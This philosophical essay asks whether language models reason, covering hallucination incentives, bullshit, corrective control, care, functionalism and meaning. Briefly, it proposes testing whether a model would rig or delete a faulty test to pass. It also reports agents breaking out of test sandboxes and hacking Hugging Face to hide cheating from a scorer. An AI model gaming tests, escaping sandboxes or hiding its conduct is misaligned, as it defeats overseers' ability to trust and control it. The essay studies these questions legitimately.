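Answering raises a model's expected score if p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is greater than 0, where p is the model's confidence and t is the threshold. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.9, an error loses 9 points, and a model that is 80 per cent confident would lose a point on average by answering. Right-or-wrong grading is the case where t is 0.

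The instructions would state the threshold, much as some exam instructions say that wrong answers lose marks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to produce models that guess. They can resist this pressure, since OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5.

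A confident false answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't aim at truth. A student who knowingly guesses in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers may still care a great deal about the truth. A more informative test would state different confidence thresholds and check whether the model declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong as the penalty for errors rises. To do this well, the model would have to use information about how likely it is to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can do this, but models do seem to have some of the information. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, though the match was worse afterwards.

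### Is it bullshit?

Some philosophers think that models don't aim at truth even when they get things right. They borrow Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is roughly what people say without caring whether it is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead us away from it. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says that bullshit "need not be false" and that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". For example, a student bluffing his way through an essay hides the fact that he isn't trying to report what he knows.

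The blog post takes its title from a paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), who argue that ChatGPT is a bullshitter. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker means to mislead us about what he is up to, and "soft" if he is merely indifferent to the truth. They aren't confident that chatbots have any intentions, so they argue by cases:

1. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth.
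2. If it does have intentions, they match its design, and its designers made it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text.
3. Either way it is indifferent to the truth, so it is at least a soft bullshitter.

They add, more tentatively, that it is a hard bullshitter if its function of imitating a human speaker counts as an intention.

One difficulty is that a rock doesn't intend to tell the truth either. Hicks and colleagues answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like attempts to say something true. But *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) notes that even bullshitting involves some intent or strategy. A student who bluffs does it to pass. If a model wants nothing, it isn't indifferent to the truth the way the student is. We could still call its output soft bullshit, since the definition doesn't require a purpose, but this would only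 repeat that the model isn't trying to tell the truth.

If the model does have intentions, the charge depends on the claim that its designers wanted convincing text rather than accurate text. That claim is somewhat plausible for training on human ratings, which rewards whatever the raters approve of. It is much less plausible for training on checkable answers, where a convincing wrong answer gets no reward. Even if the charge were true, it wouldn't show that models don't reason. The bluffing student has to reason about what his examiner will find plausible, even though his essay isn't an honest attempt at the truth.

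### The chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, attributes a purpose to language models. To be as generous to them as possible, he assumes that a system has a belief or desire if we need to attribute it to predict what the system will do. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where Balzac married, whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and which town a fan should visit to see where he married. The answers all fitted a wedding in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there, although in another trial its answer was Paris.

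He finds only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives some text and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would. The rules are Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which require a reply to be suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this account, the model says that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it believes this and because a true answer is a good move in the game. If a user asks for a story, the rules change and the reply no longer has to be true.

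Frankish considers whether models might instead be playing a game of predicting the next word. He says that if we tried to predict a model's answers about Balzac that way, we would have to attribute to it a huge number of detailed beliefs about word sequences, and we would learn no more from this than from knowing how the model was designed.

On Frankish's account, a model aims at truth only because the game requires it. This seems enough for reasoning, since a quiz contestant who wants the right answer only for the prize can still reason her way to it. Velleman's account doesn't require her to value truth for its own sake either, as long as something regulates her beliefs for truth.

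Frankish attributes more desires to people than to chatbots because people's speech is connected with so much else they do, while the chatbots he discusses only produce text. Many models now also edit files and run programs, so by his standard it may be useful to say that such a model wants its program to work.

### Correcting mistakes during use

Reynolds asks whether a system's outputs are answerable to the facts, meaning that a discrepancy between an output and the facts can affect whether the system produces, accepts or withdraws that output. We can investigate this without deciding what the system wants.

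A model inherits some answerability to the facts from its training. Many of the people who wrote the training text had measured things, checked them and corrected their mistakes, and the model's answers reflect those corrections. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. A model trained on propaganda wouldn't have it, because propagandists revise their text to suit their audience rather than the facts. Answerability is live, by contrast, if a new discrepancy with the facts can still change the output.

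He gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory might write it after measuring the sample with a calibrated instrument, and a model might generate it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases and could be true in both. But if the sample had contained more lead, only the laboratory would have written a different number.

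Corrective control is more demanding, because the system must be able to detect a new mistake and repair it. Reynolds's main example is code execution. Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list and tests it on four numbers. The test fails, and the model rewrites the function. This meets his five conditions:

- **Target access:** running the code gives the model information about what the function really does.
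- **Detectability:** the test specifies the correct median, so the mistake shows up.
- **Independence:** the test doesn't share the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.
- **Attribution:** the result shows that the function fails on lists of even length.
- **Effective uptake:** the model can still change the function.

A model that writes a function once and stops has no corrective control, even if the function works. A model also lacks corrective control if it writes its own test from the same misunderstanding that shaped the function, because the function will pass.

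Training on checkable answers involves a similar loop, but the loop ends when training does. In that loop, a checker corrects the model against the right answers, which Reynolds considers better than training it on a rater's approval. The finished model keeps the effects of those corrections, but it still cannot check whether a figure published this morning is correct.

A search tool lets the model look up a figure, a calculator can correct its arithmetic, and running code can expose its bugs. Reynolds expects each tool to help only with the mistakes it can reveal. He proposes testing this on medical questions. Access to records should help with questions that published guidelines answer, but much less with questions that require measuring something in a particular patient. He hasn't reported results from real systems. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess,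 because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

Reynolds says that his view, unlike the charge of bullshit, "asks for a route, not a better attitude". Asking for a route is a sensible way to make models more reliable, but the argument from intentionality is partly about attitude. A thermostat also detects and corrects discrepancies, and nobody thinks it is trying to find out the temperature. A person who checks her sums on a calculator is still trying to get them right, so it would be a poor objection to say that corrective control belongs to the model and its tools together, not the model alone.

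It is harder to tell whether the model is trying to be right or only to pass the test. One way is to give it a faulty test that a correct function would fail. A model that aims only to pass would break its function to match the test, or delete the test, while a model that aims to be right should keep the function and report that the test is wrong. Developers could train a model to respond this way to faulty code tests specifically, so the experiment should also include other faulty checks, such as an answer key with a wrong date.

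## Whether reasoning requires caring about anything

The last requirement in the argument from intentionality is that a reasoner has to care, meaning that the outcome matters to the reasoner itself. Suppose a language model is given an answer key with a wrong date, keeps the correct date and reports the mistake. A sceptic could accept that the model is in some sense trying to get things right and still point out that it loses nothing if it gets them wrong. A historian who published the wrong date, by contrast, would be embarrassed.

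### "Computers don't give a damn"

The philosopher John Haugeland gave this complaint its best-known wording in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), where he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He illustrated what it takes to understand a story with examples that include a fable about a farmer and a snake. The farmer's son steps on the snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake attacks his animals in revenge. When the farmer suggests that they are even and should be friends, the snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail.

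Haugeland says we could write out the moral as a list of platitudes, such as that losing a child is terrible and that nothing can replace one. Someone could recite the list and still miss the force of the story. He thinks only a being that cares about who it is can really read the story. Language models now produce such lists easily, which probably wouldn't have changed his mind. But this argument concerns stories about loss and folly, and it gives no reason to think solving the puzzle about the blue key ring requires caring about anything.

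His later paper "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) makes a more general argument, using chess to explain what it is to hold oneself to a standard. Suppose a player sees a rook on a square that no legal move could have taken it to. She can't ignore this, so she looks again, asks whether somebody knocked the board, and insists on putting the piece back. If she let any piece go anywhere, she wouldn't be playing chess.

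"Authentic Intentionality" (2002) applies this to science. When a result contradicts accepted theory, a responsible scientist checks whether she followed the procedure and then whether the procedure is sound. If the result persists, she may have to give up the theory. Haugeland thinks genuine thought about objects depends on this kind of commitment to a standard one could fail, and he compares the commitment to love.

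We can set out the argument from care like this:

1. Reasoning is subject to standards, so a reasoner can get it wrong.
2. The standards must be the reasoner's own: she has to hold herself to them, rather than just be assessed by others.
3. Nobody can hold herself to a standard unless it matters to her whether she meets it.
4. Nothing matters to a language model.
5. So language models do not reason.

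*The Word Made Lifeless*, an essay in The Hedgehog Review, gives some support to premise 3 by arguing that devotion to truth is only a whim unless the person sees great value in thinking clearly. But the argument depends on what "matters" means. If it means only that the reasoner reliably notices and corrects breaches, premise 3 is plausible, and a machine could meet the condition. If it means that the reasoner feels something or has something to lose, premise 4 is more plausible, but it is less clear why holding oneself to a standard should require that.

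### Heidegger and Cantwell Smith

Haugeland drew heavily on Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), which makes care (*Sorge*) the basic structure of human existence. Care here means that people always find themselves in a situation they didn't choose, are busy with the things around them, and are concerned with what they might do or become. It doesn't mean worry or kindness. A carpenter who finds a hammer too heavy puts it down and reaches for another. Heidegger thinks the statement "The hammer is heavy", understood as ascribing a property to an object, comes from and depends on this practical involvement.

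That could be a good account of how people come to make statements and draw inferences from them, but it doesn't follow that every inference requires caring about something. Children may learn to count because they want their share of the sweets, but an adult can count ceiling tiles without wanting anything from them.

wayfarer places the theologian Paul Tillich alongside Heidegger. Tillich held that everyone has an "ultimate concern", something of unconditional importance, and wayfarer thinks that reasoning without this background would have the right form but no real content. This is a very strong claim, since we don't usually ask what someone's ultimate concern is before we accept that she has solved a crossword.

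Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, makes a more moderate claim in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers do extremely well, from judgement, which is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible to the actual situation. A system with judgement must be able to distinguish the world from its own representation of it, and must give priority to the world. For example, a program that schedules operations might reckon perfectly with the hospital's records, but a surgeon with judgement will stop if the patient in front of her doesn't match the record, because she is committed to the patient.

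Smith's distinction is useful, but it doesn't by itself support the conclusion that models don't reason. Using the records to work out which operations can share a theatre seems to be reasoning, although Smith would call it reckoning. His view fits better with the claim that models lack something the best human thinking has.

### Needing to stay alive

Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, have a biological account of why nothing matters to a computer. The philosopher Hans Jonas observed that an organism, unlike a stone, has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to go on existing. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson developed this idea using the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food for the bacterium because the bacterium needs it to keep producing its own parts, not because of chemistry alone.

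Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005) added that things matter to an organism only if, besides staying alive, it can detect that it is heading towards breakdown and do something about it. A system that merely survives until it breaks down has no way of treating some conditions as worse than others.

A language model doesn't seem to meet either condition. Its weights can stay on a disk for years without any activity, and a wrong answer doesn't damage them. Developers may withdraw a model that makes too many mistakes, but the model doesn't ordinarily keep itself in existence by answering correctly. A text-only model is very far from the robots that Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) proposed, which would be built from soft, vulnerable materials and have to regulate their own condition, so that they would have something to lose.

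But much of what people care about has little to do with staying alive. A hunger striker may reason carefully about how to help her cause while her body fails. Some enactivists reply that people also maintain habits and social identities, which can break down too. This helps explain the hunger striker, but if maintaining a habit or an identity is enough for caring, the system may not have to be alive, and a software agent that worked to preserve its projects might qualify.

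The bacterium also shows that having something at stake isn't enough for reasoning. Enactivists can agree, since they claim only that it is necessary. They then have to explain why a process that goes from premises to a conclusion would stop being reasoning if the system carrying it out had no needs.

### Judging which ends are worth having

Kant's followers connect reason with care in another way. The philosopher Sasha Mudd published an essay in *Aeon* in 2026 after hearing a computer scientist say that intelligence is optimising and getting better at it with experience, and that language models do both. Mudd thinks this claim revives David Hume's view of reason. Optimising needs a target. *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* (2026), a newspaper column about the essay, gives the example of a navigation program, which finds the fastest route to a destination it didn't choose.

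Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021) explains that for Hume, acting rationally means going along with our desires, so he rejects the common view that someone tempted by an unhealthy piece of cake has to choose between reason and desire. Julian Baggini, who defends Hume, compares reason to a map, which helps us act only if the passions supply a destination.

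Mudd sides with Kant. In a passage that Science and Culture quotes, she says that reason can find efficient means to ends we already have and can also judge whether those ends are "worthy of us". We can ask whether an end is justified and whether pursuing it would treat other people as mere tools. She adds that a rational being can act for the sake of a future it has imagined and proposed for itself, such as a repaired friendship or a reformed law.

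Downes (2026) disagrees with Mudd in a commentary that shares the essay's title, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, and fairly complains that she leaves out Hume's moral sense. Hume thought that people feel approval and disapproval of characters and actions, so a follower of Hume can criticise an end without giving reason the power to set ends. Hume and Kant would still agree that a being with no passions and no power to set ends would have no reason to do anything.

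This is an argument about practical reasoning. The woman who asks whether her key is from the blue ring doesn't need anyone to judge whether her ends are worthy. Even if the full power of reason includes judging ends, a system could have part of that power without the rest. Mudd could reply that the parts form a unity and that we misdescribe human reason when we separate them. But she would then have to explain why a person working through a logic puzzle seems to use only one part.

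Mudd also worries about what happens to people who let machines think for them. According to SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026), she uses "technocentrism" to mean treating "output-relative performance as a sufficient standard" for assessing intelligent activity. In a column for Prospect, she warns that a society seeking ever faster shortcuts to knowledge will weaken its capacity to learn. She may well be right, but students would have good reasons to write their own essays even if language models could reason perfectly.

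Kant's view is also compatible with reasoning machines. A Time essay on Kant argues that an algorithm picking the most likely next word isn't choosing, but that his philosophy doesn't rule out a machine that does. The essay suggests that such a machine would have to sense the world physically as well as represent it in code, and experience the difference between the two.

### Owning a conclusion

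Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models don't own what they produce, and his main conclusion is that they aren't morally responsible. He says responsibility requires the ability to make commitments, which in turn requires original intentionality and the ability to regard an action as one's own. Someone who promises to return a book can later recognise that she has broken her promise, and can defend or regret what she did, whereas a person who hurts somebody during an epileptic seizure hasn't committed herself to anything.

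Keshet applies this to reasoning too. Suppose a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program picks the most common answer. Keshet says the model hasn't compared the solutions as competing reasons or endorsed one as its own conclusion. He also argues that when a model gives different answers to the same question, the variation comes from random sampling, not from choice.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. But developers can switch sampling off so that the model always produces the most probable token, and this wouldn't give the model any commitments or remove any it had. Keshet also says that models don't learn from their own outputs and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own sampled outputs.

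The more serious part of his argument is that nothing in the model endorses or disowns a conclusion. A model can write "I was wrong about that", but this alone is weak evidence of commitment because people often write those words. The evidence would be stronger if the model used a conclusion in later steps, defended it against bad objections and withdrew it when given a good one. Keshet would probably say that this only resembles commitment, because the model has no point of view from which the conclusion is its own. Robert Brandom, by contrast, explains commitment through the roles that speakers play in giving and asking for reasons.

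### Borrowed goals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, argues that the roughly 1,200 agents were obeying, not rebelling, because they broke out to carry out an assigned task more perfectly. He defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own ends and concludes that these systems lack it.

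The agents adopted some goals that nobody had assigned. According to Fernández-Macías, they hacked the platform to hide their cheating from a scorer that didn't exist. He can reply that these goals served the assigned one, but people's goals often serve other goals too. Someone may want a car only to get to a job, and want the job only for the money.

It isn't clear why a goal that came from elsewhere couldn't matter to the system that has it. People get many of their goals from parents, teachers and employers, and their concern for their children from evolution. If a goal's origin determined whether it was someone's own, very few people would have goals of their own. A nurse who entered the profession because her mother insisted may come to care about it deeply.

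A better version of the objection is that people can examine the ends they were given and sometimes reject them. The nurse could decide to leave. A model can write arguments against its assigned goal, and it may refuse a task, but training could have produced the refusal too. A more informative test would be whether the model could give up a goal for reasons its training hadn't prepared it to accept, though many people would also find that hard.

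### The indifferent logician

The claim that reasoning requires caring about something could mean that there is no reasoning without caring, that nobody reasons well without it, or that reasoning about what to do requires it. These claims need different evidence.

Suppose an insurance company pays a logician by the hour to prove a theorem about its software. She has come to find her subject pointless, doesn't care whether the theorem is true, and expects nobody to read the proof. Her fee doesn't depend on what she finds. She still produces a correct proof. It would be very odd to say that she hadn't reasoned.

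A defender of the argument from care can reply that someone indifferent to the proof she is paid to write still cares about something, such as the fee. But caring about money isn't what makes her steps inferences, since she could draw the same conclusions while thinking only of going home. The defender could say instead that she must care about the standards of proof, because she repairs a step when she sees that it doesn't follow. If caring means only this, it adds little to the requirement that a reasoner aim at truth, and a model that repairs its own steps might also care in this sense.

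The example doesn't refute one version of the claim. The logician is bored with logic, but she cares about many other things, and perhaps she learned to follow standards because they once mattered to her. A defender can say that a being that had never cared about anything couldn't have standards. No human example could refute this, because every human reasoner has cared about something. But that fact alone doesn't show that reasoning requires caring, since every human reasoner has also had a body and parents.

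Caring is more plausibly a part of reasoning well. Someone who cares about the truth, like Haugeland's scientist, is more likely to check her working and look for evidence against her view. But caring about the answer can also make people reason worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2013) gave more than 1,000 Americans a table of numbers and asked what it showed. They told some participants that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream and others that they came from a study of gun control. In the gun control version, people were more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. So caring helps when it is about getting the answer right, and good habits of checking could provide much of the same benefit.

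### Patients who reason well and decide badly

Reasoning about what to do seems most closely connected with caring. John Ganz (2026), in *Reason v. Rule*, appeals to Aristotle's distinction between technique, which follows rules for producing things, and practical wisdom, which is knowing the right thing to do in a particular situation. Aristotle said that young people can be good at mathematics without being practically wise, because wisdom takes long experience. Ganz thinks AI has only technique and so can't deliberate. But if Aristotle was right about the young, mathematical reasoning doesn't require practical wisdom.

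Studies of brain damage provide some evidence. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in tumour surgery. The damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and above the eyes. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, went bankrupt after a bad business venture, and could take hours to choose a restaurant because he kept comparing the menus and seating plans. In later tests with invented social problems, he could list possible actions and predict their consequences. Damasio reports that EVR then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

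Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) designed a card game to reproduce this difficulty in the laboratory. Players start with $2,000 in play money and choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. They don't know how many cards they will choose or how the decks differ. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty:

| Decks | Win per card | Won over ten cards | Lost over ten cards | Net result |
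|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B.

In a 1997 version, the researchers tested ten healthy people and six patients, measured how much their skin sweated, and stopped the game regularly to ask what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say it was bad, while the patients never showed this increase in sweating. Seven of the healthy players eventually worked out which decks were better, and the other three chose well anyway. Three of the patients also worked it out but kept choosing badly.

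Damasio explains this with his somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily feelings learned from past rewards and punishments mark some options as good or bad. Without these feelings, a person can know which option is better and still fail to choose it. On this view, the three patients had drawn the right conclusion about the decks, but it didn't matter to them in the way needed to guide their choices.

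Later studies cast doubt on parts of this explanation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so unconscious feelings may not have guided them before they knew. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that decks A and B look better at the start because their large penalties come later. When they moved the penalties earlier, patients with ventromedial damage chose as well as healthy players. In the original game, the patients may therefore have struggled to abandon a preference they had learned from early wins.

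The evidence counts against the claim that reasoning requires care, at least if care means the emotional responses that these patients lack. They could still pass tests of reasoning, and some learned how the game worked. The evidence gives some support to the claim that good decisions depend on such responses. It can't show what would happen to someone who cared about nothing, because the patients still had preferences and wanted to win.

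### Could a trained-in goal count as care?

People often say that a chess program wants to win. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, for treating whether the program really wants to win as a question about the definition of "want". The essay argues that the answer affects what we should expect an AI system to do. That may be true, but we can predict a chess program's moves very well without assuming that it cares about losing.

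The philosopher Patrick Butlin separates agency from desire. In "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (2022), he argues that training by reinforcement learning can produce agents, while training on individual correct answers does not. A reinforcement learner has to learn to choose actions for what they make possible later, as when a chess program gives up a pawn for an attack, whereas a network that learns to label photographs only has to get each label right. By this standard, pretraining wouldn't make a language model an agent, but reinforcement learning on long tasks might, since the model learns to take steps that are useful only for what they lead to.

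Butlin's account of desire, in "Why Hunger Is Not a Desire" (2017), is more demanding. He distinguishes basic drives such as hunger from desires for particular outcomes. Experiments on rats show the difference. Rats that learned to press a lever for food when they were well fed don't press it more once they are hungry, unless they have already eaten that food while hungry. They first have to learn how good the food is when they are hungry before hunger makes them pursue it.

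A system can be an agent without desiring anything. It might have learned habits that used to lead to reward, without representing the reward or any other outcome as worth having. An essay in e-flux (2026) argues similarly that simple neural networks can behave purposively without representing a goal "as a reason for acting". A released language model no longer receives the rewards that shaped it, so being rewarded for correct answers in training doesn't show that it now wants to give them. To want that, it would need an internal state that represents a correct answer as worth reaching and leads it to choose its steps accordingly.

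If researchers found such a state, an enactivist would still say that nothing is at stake for the model. A functionalist could answer that caring about something is just having states that play this kind of role, perhaps along with others that make the system persist and notice when it fails. They would agree on how the model works but not on whether to call it care.

It is also hard to say who would be doing the caring. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Tim Crane, Arnold (2026) attributes to Crane the view that having a mind involves being an organism with a point of view. Hundreds of thousands of people may be using the same model at once, and it is hard to see how they could all be talking to something with a single point of view. One could attribute care to each conversation separately, so that a goal could matter within a conversation for as long as it lasted.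 The same weights could then serve opposing goals at the same time, such as helping one user win an argument and helping her opponent refute her.

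## Functionalism: why playing the right role might be enough

When a sceptic names something that language models lack, such as care, a functionalist will usually ask what it does for a reasoner and whether some state of the model could do the same job. These questions make sense only if we can define reasoning by causes and effects.

A turnstile shows how a functional definition works. When it is locked, pushing the bar does nothing, and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, pushing the bar lets one person through and locks it again. These rules define both states together by how each responds to a coin or a push and which state comes next.

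A functionalist can define reasoning in the same way. Take the woman who wants to know whether her key is from the blue ring. A system works out the answer if:

- learning that every key from the blue ring opens a door on the third floor, and that her key opens no door there, puts it into a separate state for each premise;
- the two premise states together produce a conclusion state, which neither would produce alone;
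- the conclusion state leads it to answer "no" and, if it can act, to look for the ring the key really belongs to;
- it gives up the conclusion if it learns that a premise is false, unless something else supports it.

Each premise state also has to play the same role in other inferences. If the woman picks up a different key and knows it is from the blue ring, the system should conclude that this key opens a door on the third floor. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare inferential transitions are a stricter version of the same idea.

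A defender of the argument from intentionality will say that even if a system meets all these conditions, its states might not be about keys, or it might not care whether it is right. The functionalist can require more causes and effects, such as a state that depends on real keys, or one that makes the system check its answer when a mistake would be serious. She can also ask what difference the supposedly missing property would make. If the system would draw the same conclusions from the same premises without it, and withdraw them in response to the same objections, she thinks the system lacks nothing that reasoning needs.

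Many philosophers think functionalism fails for conscious experience, because we can imagine something that has all the right causes and effects but feels nothing. This objection matters less for reasoning, which people often seem to do unconsciously.

It is harder to decide how detailed the roles should be. Ned Block pointed out in the 1970s that functionalists can include too much detail or too little. If the definition of reasoning includes how long people take over each step and which fallacies they tend to commit, no creature with a very different brain could reason. If it includes little more than questions and answers, too many things will count as reasoning.

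### A machine that looks everything up

Behaviourists leave out the internal steps. They hold that a system is intelligent if it is disposed to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Block imagined a machine that would pass this test but, he thought, be about as intelligent as a toaster. Programmers write out every conversation, up to some fixed length, in which one of the speakers always responds sensibly. When a person types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those words and prints the next line. When she replies, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line.

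Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many strings of words. A language with 50,000 words has 50,000^1,000, or roughly 10^4,699, strings of 1,000 words. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, 10^1,000 strings would remain, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because behaviourists claimed that the right dispositions are all there is to intelligence.

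The functionalist's definition explains what is wrong with such an extraordinary machine, even if we reasonably distrust our intuitions about it. When someone types in the puzzle about the blue ring, the machine finds the entry for that exact text. If she had asked about a different key, it would have found another entry, and nothing that produced the first answer would have helped produce the second. Someone could change the first answer to "yes" without changing any of the others. So the machine has no single state for the premise that every key from the blue ring opens a door on the third floor.

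Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, rejects this emphasis on what happens inside. He argues that an artefact could have a conscious, intelligent mind if its input-output architecture were comparable to a human brain's, whatever its internal structure. He accepts that this sets a much lower bar for machines than most experts do. That bar seems too low for reasoning. If we learned that a student had looked up every answer in a book, we would stop saying that she had worked them out, even if the answers were all correct.

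Block said that any intelligence his lookup-table machine shows belongs to its programmers, who had to think of all the sensible replies. A language model has nothing like enough room for such a table, which counts against a sceptic who would likewise credit its intelligence to the people who wrote its training text. There are about 10^47 strings of just ten words, while a model with a trillion weights has only 10^12 numbers to store everything it has learned. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

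A model must therefore produce most of its answers by combining things it reuses. This doesn't show that the model reasons, because it could be blending its answers to similar puzzles without having a separate state for either premise.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Sceptics often say that models only simulate reasoning. Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. The usual reply is that some simulations do the thing they simulate. For example, a phone's calculator app simulates a pocket calculator, and it still adds numbers.

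To tell whether a simulation of a process is also an instance of it, we can list what makes something an instance, then check whether the simulation has those features or only represents them. A rainstorm consists of falling water, but a simulated one contains only numbers that represent water. Adding means going from any two numbers to their sum, and a phone does that. Simulated digestion doesn't break down food, but a program that simulates a chess player really does play chess. Sometimes the answer depends on what the program is connected to. A program that simulates a pilot doesn't fly anything by itself, but it could fly a plane if engineers connected it to the controls.

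A simulation of a process is the real thing if the process consists only in a pattern of inputs, steps and outputs, and the simulation has that pattern and whatever connections the process requires. But the two sides disagree about what reasoning consists in. A functionalist will say that a model reasons if it meets the conditions in her definition. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires a living body with needs will say that the model only represents a reasoner. Calling a model's reasoning "simulated" therefore isn't a separate argument against it, because we can't tell whether the word applies until we know what reasoning requires.

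Searle would deny that even the phone adds, except as its users interpret it. His view gets some support from a simple electronic component whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. The component computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if high voltage stands for "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Nothing inside the component determines which of these it computes. A functionalist can reply that we should look at what the rest of the machine does with the output, and in a big enough system the causes and effects may rule out all but one interpretation. The example of addition is convincing only if something like this reply is right.

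Kempt and Lavie accept the word "simulated" but deny that it counts against models. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think this can be purely behavioural. A model imitates a person thinking aloud, uses what it has written to take the next step, and can sometimes correct its own mistakes. They compare this to children who learn to reason by copying others, and to adults who use shortcuts without grasping the principles behind them. They conclude that some reasoning is "a behavior for which intentionality, understanding, and other elements are optional".

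Kempt and Lavie concede that simulated reasoning is only a subset of what people do, and that it is brittle. Unusual inputs easily disrupt it, one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and models lack the grounding and common sense that would help them distinguish cases that only look similar. Kempt and Lavie also take seriously the view of Felin and Holweg (2024) that systems which learn only from data can't make strict deductions. That may concede too much, since Millière and Buckner report that models are getting better at competition mathematics, where solutions require valid step-by-step proofs.

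The difficulty with their view is the word "behavioural". Block's machine would also solve problems, and it could print every step of a person thinking aloud. Kempt and Lavie could exclude the machine by requiring that a solution come from the system's own intellectual capacity, but they would then have to say what makes a capacity intellectual. The obvious answer is that it works through the right kind of internal steps. The imitation would then count as reasoning because of how its steps depend on one another, and its resemblance to human thinking would be irrelevant.

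### Meaning from inference

A functionalist who agrees that reasoning requires meaningful states has to explain meaning in terms of roles too. According to conceptual role semantics, an influential version of which Block published in 1986, a concept gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. The easiest example is "and". Anyone who understands it will infer either half of "it's cold and it's raining" from the whole, and the whole from the two halves. There seems to be nothing else to know about the word. These rules even settle whether the electronic component computes "and" or "or", once we know which voltage counts as accepting a sentence.

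Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models learn these roles. According to Millière and Buckner, Piantadosi and Hill think the debate has focused too much on reference. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists, because we know how the idea is related to others. People used their concepts when they wrote the training text, so a model can learn from the text how those concepts are related without seeing anything. This is plausible, but a defender of grounding can reply that we understand "perpetual motion machine" only because "motion" and "machine" do refer to things.

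Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe some evidence that models learn such relations. In the study that tested GPT-3 on colour words, Patel and Pavlick also showed it grids of 0s with a single 1 and told it which direction the 1 was in. After seeing examples of only north and east, GPT-3 could give the right answers for south and west. It could do this even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched their usual directions. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions are related, and needed only a few examples to map them all onto the grid.

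A well-known objection to conceptual role semantics is that it makes meaning holistic. If every inference involving a word contributes to its meaning, any difference in belief is a difference in meaning. A locksmith infers things about keys that her customers don't, so she and they would mean different things by "key" and could never strictly disagree about one. The same problem arises within a single person's reasoning. When the woman concludes that her key isn't from the blue ring, she becomes ready to draw new inferences about it, so the meaning of her words would change between the premises and the conclusion.

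One response is that only some inferences fix the meaning of a word, but philosophers have never agreed on how to choose them. Another is that two people's meanings need only be similar. That seems right for everyday conversation, though we must already know which of their concepts match before we can count the inferences they share.

The other main objection is that inferences lead from one sentence to another and may not determine when any sentence is true. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imagined community, texts match ours but mean different things. Its members would make the same inferences with "key" as we do, but their sentences would be true in different circumstances.

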